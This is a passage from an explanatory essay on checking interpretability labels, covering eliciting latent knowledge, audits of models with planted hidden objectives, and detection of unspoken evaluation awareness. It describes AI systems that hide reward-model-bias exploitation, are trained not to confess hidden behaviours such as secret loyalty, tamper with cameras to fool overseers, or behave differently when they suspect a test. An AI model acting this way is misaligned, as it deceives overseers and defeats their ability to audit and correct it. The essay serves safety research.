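The fragment-length result is probably better than chance, which is encouraging for a hypothesis that came from inside a network. But the intervals are too wide to establish that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's better than methylation does. Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, which suggests that the classifier doesn't simply detect any disease of the nervous system.

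Goodfire acknowledges that it can't tell whether fragment length reflects the disease or the way the data was collected. The separate group makes it less likely that a quirk of the original samples is the explanation, but both studies could have handled patients' blood differently from healthy people's. Ruling that out would take larger groups and laboratory work on how the disease might change the fragments.

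### What an outside referee can settle

Chess and biology are good places to look for unknown concepts because games and experiments can show that an idea is wrong. A chess plan wins or loses games, and a protein's melting temperature doesn't depend on how anyone labels the network's features. Schut and colleagues scored people's puzzle answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's moves, which is reasonable only because AlphaZero had already shown its strength by winning. If the network's quality had been unknown, higher scores would have shown only that people can imitate it.

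Even in these fields, an outside measurement tests a claim about the world more directly than a claim about the network. Goodfire's simple classifier could work even if the nine features represented something correlated with fragment length. It could also fail even if "fragment length" described the features perfectly, because Pleiades might have learned a quirk of one set of blood samples. A scientist looking for a blood test needs only the result in patients, but someone who wants to know what Pleiades computes would still have to intervene on its features.

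This difference matters more for a language model's beliefs. If an analyst labels a state "the user is a doctor" and the user is actually a plumber, the label may still be right, because the model may have been mistaken about the user. Looking up the user's job would test the model's accuracy rather than the label. Researchers can often treat a label that fits the world as evidence about a chess or protein model, because training pushed the model towards winning moves or predictions that fit real proteins. A language model also learns to represent errors, fiction and other people's opinions, so a label's fit to the facts is much weaker evidence of what a state means.

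Plans are harder still, because a plan that the model abandons or conceals may leave no trace in its text. Auditors of language models therefore sometimes have to train a secret into a model, so that they know the right answer in advance, and check whether an investigator can find it.

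## How an auditor who knows less than the model can check a label

An ordinary model has no planted secret for an auditor to check a label against, and if the model knows more than she does, a label can be wrong in ways she can't see. This is a case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answers.

### Two reporters with the same score

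*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it but tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows about the tampering.

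One possible remedy is to train a reporter, an addition to the AI that reads its internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the training examples all come from simple cases. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator reports what the AI's internal states represent about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

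The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss. They disagree when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, because the human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. If people had mislabelled some training examples, training would even favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

A label for an internal state can fail in the same way. Suppose an analyst finds a direction that is active whenever the diamond is safe, and labels it "diamond is safe". The direction might instead represent "a person watching would think the diamond is safe". Both labels fit every example she can judge from the video, so more examples of that kind won't show which is correct.

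The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one situation, while in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to another difference between the situations, such as a stranger in the building, without reporting on the diamond.

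### An impossibility result

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) remains an unsolved problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. When a model is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also truthful, so rewarding correct answers can seem like a way to train honesty.

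Their main theorem shows that this can fail even if the feedback is perfect during training. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among models that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict rather than the truth. For example, a model might learn to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. It could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these predictions would differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the model can learn their pattern, every model that performs optimally will be dishonest.

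The first result shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. It applies only to methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback but don't offer a solution. They also assume that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of an unfamiliar network.

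*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and makes the model's answers depend on that quality. The aim is for the model, once in use, to give the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. This still relies on the model generalising correctly beyond the evaluators it was trained with.

### Five checks

An auditor can't yet prove that a label is right, but she can make particular kinds of error less likely.

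| Check | What it helps rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Labels that only fit the examples that suggested them | False labels that make the same predictions as the true one |
| Intervene on the state | States that merely accompany the behaviour | Other meanings that would have the same effect |
| Compare the label with matched rivals | Labels that only get the subject right | Rivals that nobody thought of |
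| Compare independently built methods | Quirks of one method | Mistakes that the methods share |
| Try the method on planted-behaviour models | Methods that can't find even a known secret | Failures on behaviour that nobody planted |

The first four test a label, while the last tests the method that produced it.

In the diamond example, the label "the diamond is safe" could pass several of these checks and still be wrong. If the auditor strengthens the direction and the AI stops guarding the vault, the direction affects the AI's behavior. But the AI chooses plans by how they look to people, so the label "a person watching would think the diamond is safe" predicts the same result. To tell the two labels apart, the auditor could tamper with a camera and stage a theft that the video doesn't show. If the direction becomes inactive, she can reject the second label. The direction might still represent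 "the best-informed person involved would think the diamond is safe", and only a theft that fooled everyone, including her, would reveal that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of two methods agreeing. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text, suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. A second method, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output, also found this earlier answer and showed that it contributed more to the output than the tool's result did.

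The agreement is useful because the two methods work differently, but it supports only the claim they share. The NLA's explanations also mentioned deception, though only when Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The second method did not test that interpretation.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

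If a label correctly describes why a model did something, it should help predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* on behaviour nobody had planted. An AI agent searched models' answers, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", this fell to 1 of 30, so the original names had probably caused the mistake.

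Each experiment provides a question with a known answer, namely whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. They asked another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate the probability of such a change. The agent saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the output of one interpretability tool. The tools were an NLA, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, and an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations.

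None of the tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the agent's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Results were similar with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but rarely the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the NLA's output in only 0.6% of cases. A list of accurate labels can therefore leave out the explanation an auditor needs.

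The agent was not allowed to edit the prompt or intervene on the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment, so the result is not evidence against interventions. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without trying the edit, which makes it unclear how well any tool could have done. The causes were all visible in the prompt, whereas auditors most want these tools for things the transcript doesn't show.

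Karvonen and colleagues also question how much auditors need NLAs to suggest hypotheses. They took four causes that earlier work had found with an NLA, including the faulty training data that made Claude answer in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, the first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, choosing between hypotheses seems at least as important a problem as thinking of them.

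Asking the model itself may not solve this problem either. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour became about as accurate as Opus 4.8. But a Qwen model and a Llama model trained to predict each other did as well as the models trained to predict themselves. The training therefore gave no sign that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks.

### Audits with a planted answer

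Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had built in 2025 to have a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models had 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

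The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or a search of the training data. To win, the auditor's report had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Listing the habits was not enough. The researchers trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents.

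According to Anthropic, auditors without training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found that the NLA's explanations described it as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had an accurately labeled feature for chocolate in recipes, but none of its features revealed the shared motive.

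The training data was also very informative. Auditors who could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA. They did better than auditors who could search all the data, because those auditors tended to assume that the fault lay in later training and looked there first. The NLA helped the auditors with all the data but not those with only the first-stage data.

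The NLA's wins were still a small minority, and it started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already reflected the invented documents. A version trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule because they thought it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing.

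A larger benchmark gave less encouraging results for interpretability tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

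The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second language model write many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or changed activations helped in some cases. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but success stayed at about 34% if it had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

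The way researchers plant a behaviour can therefore determine whether a tool seems to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret such models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. So a failed audit is weak evidence that the tool's labels were wrong.

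Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to spot. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave a concept active in unrelated conversations. If a model was trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of an answer but appear nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviours often depend on something in the prompt, so the concepts behind them don't stand out in this way.

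In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found such traces even before the user's message begins. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-keeping version and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, although none had written anything. Compared with the best alternatives, the method was less successful at detecting the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow examples such as bad medical advice.

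One of Bazzani and Mossing's benchmarks uses facts that are on record but not stated in the text, rather than planted ones. Examples are a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language, and the period in which a book was written. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than when it read the text. Its activations therefore contained information that it did not reliably report when asked, which is a small version of the ELK problem. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would not have needed the NLA.

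### Does the model suspect a test?

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test, and what it writes is an unreliable guide to whether it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

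Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses to look for unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. They flagged a response if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the number of flagged responses rose or fell as expected.

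The first check compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. On one set of coding problems, it flagged 26%. Anthropic reports less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the NLA flagged two, both about designing tests.

For the second, the researchers took Claude's activations for a prompt saying that it was being tested, subtracted its activations for a similar control prompt, and steered Claude with the difference. Adding this direction increased the share of flagged responses on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced the share.

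The third was to make the tests more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. On all eleven tests, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results would be surprising if the explanations had nothing to do with tests. Šekrst and Geld object that the results do not show that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to all three changes in the same way, so the likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is close to 1. Another problem is that the steering experiment added information about testing to the activations, so it mainly shows that the NLA can detect such information when it is present.

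An auditor could look for cases where the explanations make different predictions. A student who pastes an exam question into a chat gives the model an artificial prompt but isn't testing it. A tester might write like an ordinary user but accidentally leave a file named "safety evaluation" where the model can read it. If the state represents suspicion of a test, it should be active with the tester and, provided the model classifies the student as a genuine user, inactive with the student.

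Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat their figures as probabilities. A score of 20% does not mean Claude thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time. In a test of whether Claude would use blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test or the symbol in its reasoning. This gave them a known result for each prompt to check predictions against. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. They built all of these on the original model, without information about what the symbol meant. None predicted the symbol reliably, even though the researchers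 consider this setting easier than a real audit. They did not test NLAs.

The symbol is an imperfect reference for checking a label. When the prompt identified the model as one that used the symbol but did not mention a test, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a set of multiple-choice questions but only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests. Its use may have depended heavily on whether a prompt looked like a quiz. When the prompt also stated that this was an evaluation, the symbol appeared in 94.3% of answers to the harmful requests, which is good evidence that it was connected to the idea of a test and not just to a format.

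### Combining checks

Several imperfect checks can together give strong evidence that a label is true, but only if false labels often fail them. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 labels, of which 100 are true. A weak check and a strong check each pass 90% of the true labels, but the weak check also passes 60% of the false ones, while the strong check passes only 10% of them.

| Labels must pass | True labels left | False labels left | Chance that a remaining label is true |
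|---|---|---|---|
| One weak check | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| One strong check | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two independent strong checks | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two strong checks that share mistakes | 81 | 45 | 64% |

In the last row, half of the false labels that pass the first check also pass the second. This could happen if both checks used the same language model as a judge, or if both used prompts that didn't separate a test from an artificial format.

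It would take 11 independent weak checks to reach 90%, and about 69% of the true labels would fail at least one of them. Finding one case where a label and its closest rival predict different things is usually a better use of an auditor's time than repeating a check both would pass.

Planted behaviours and matched rivals can help the auditor estimate these pass rates. But the estimates come from labels that people can understand, and a check may be much worse at catching false labels for concepts that people lack.

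### From planted behaviours to superhuman models

In most of these tests, the auditor was more capable than the model it audited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the much older Haiku 3.5, and Opus 4.8 made predictions about Gemma 3 27B. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in their training experiments and note that only a model of roughly equal ability could investigate a frontier model. Success in such audits is weak evidence that an auditor could audit a model that knows more than the auditor does.

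People also chose the planted behaviours, so words for them already existed. A tool that could report only what people would recognise might get a perfect score on every planted model and still miss whatever is new in a superhuman model. This is the human simulator problem again, except that researchers are choosing between tools instead of training a reporter. Adding more planted behaviours would broaden the benchmark but not remove this limit.

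Failures are more informative, because if a tool can't find a simple secret that someone deliberately planted, there is little reason to trust it with a subtle one. An exception is a tool that fails only because of how the researchers planted the secret, so it helps to plant secrets with several training methods.

Better evidence would come from audits in which the auditor is weaker than the model and a third party knows the answer. In chess, a club player could use a label to predict which of two plans AlphaZero will choose, in positions where the label and a matched rival label favour different plans. AlphaZero's choice would show which label predicted correctly, even if the player couldn't judge the plans. Unlike the teaching tests with grandmasters, this would test a label against a specific alternative.

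Researchers could repeat the experiment with increasingly weak players to see how quickly the checks become less accurate as the knowledge gap grows. If accuracy hardly fell, that would be some reason to expect the checks to work on models slightly better than the best human experts. It would be much weaker evidence about a model so far ahead that nobody could supply the rival label or recognise a position that distinguishes the two labels.
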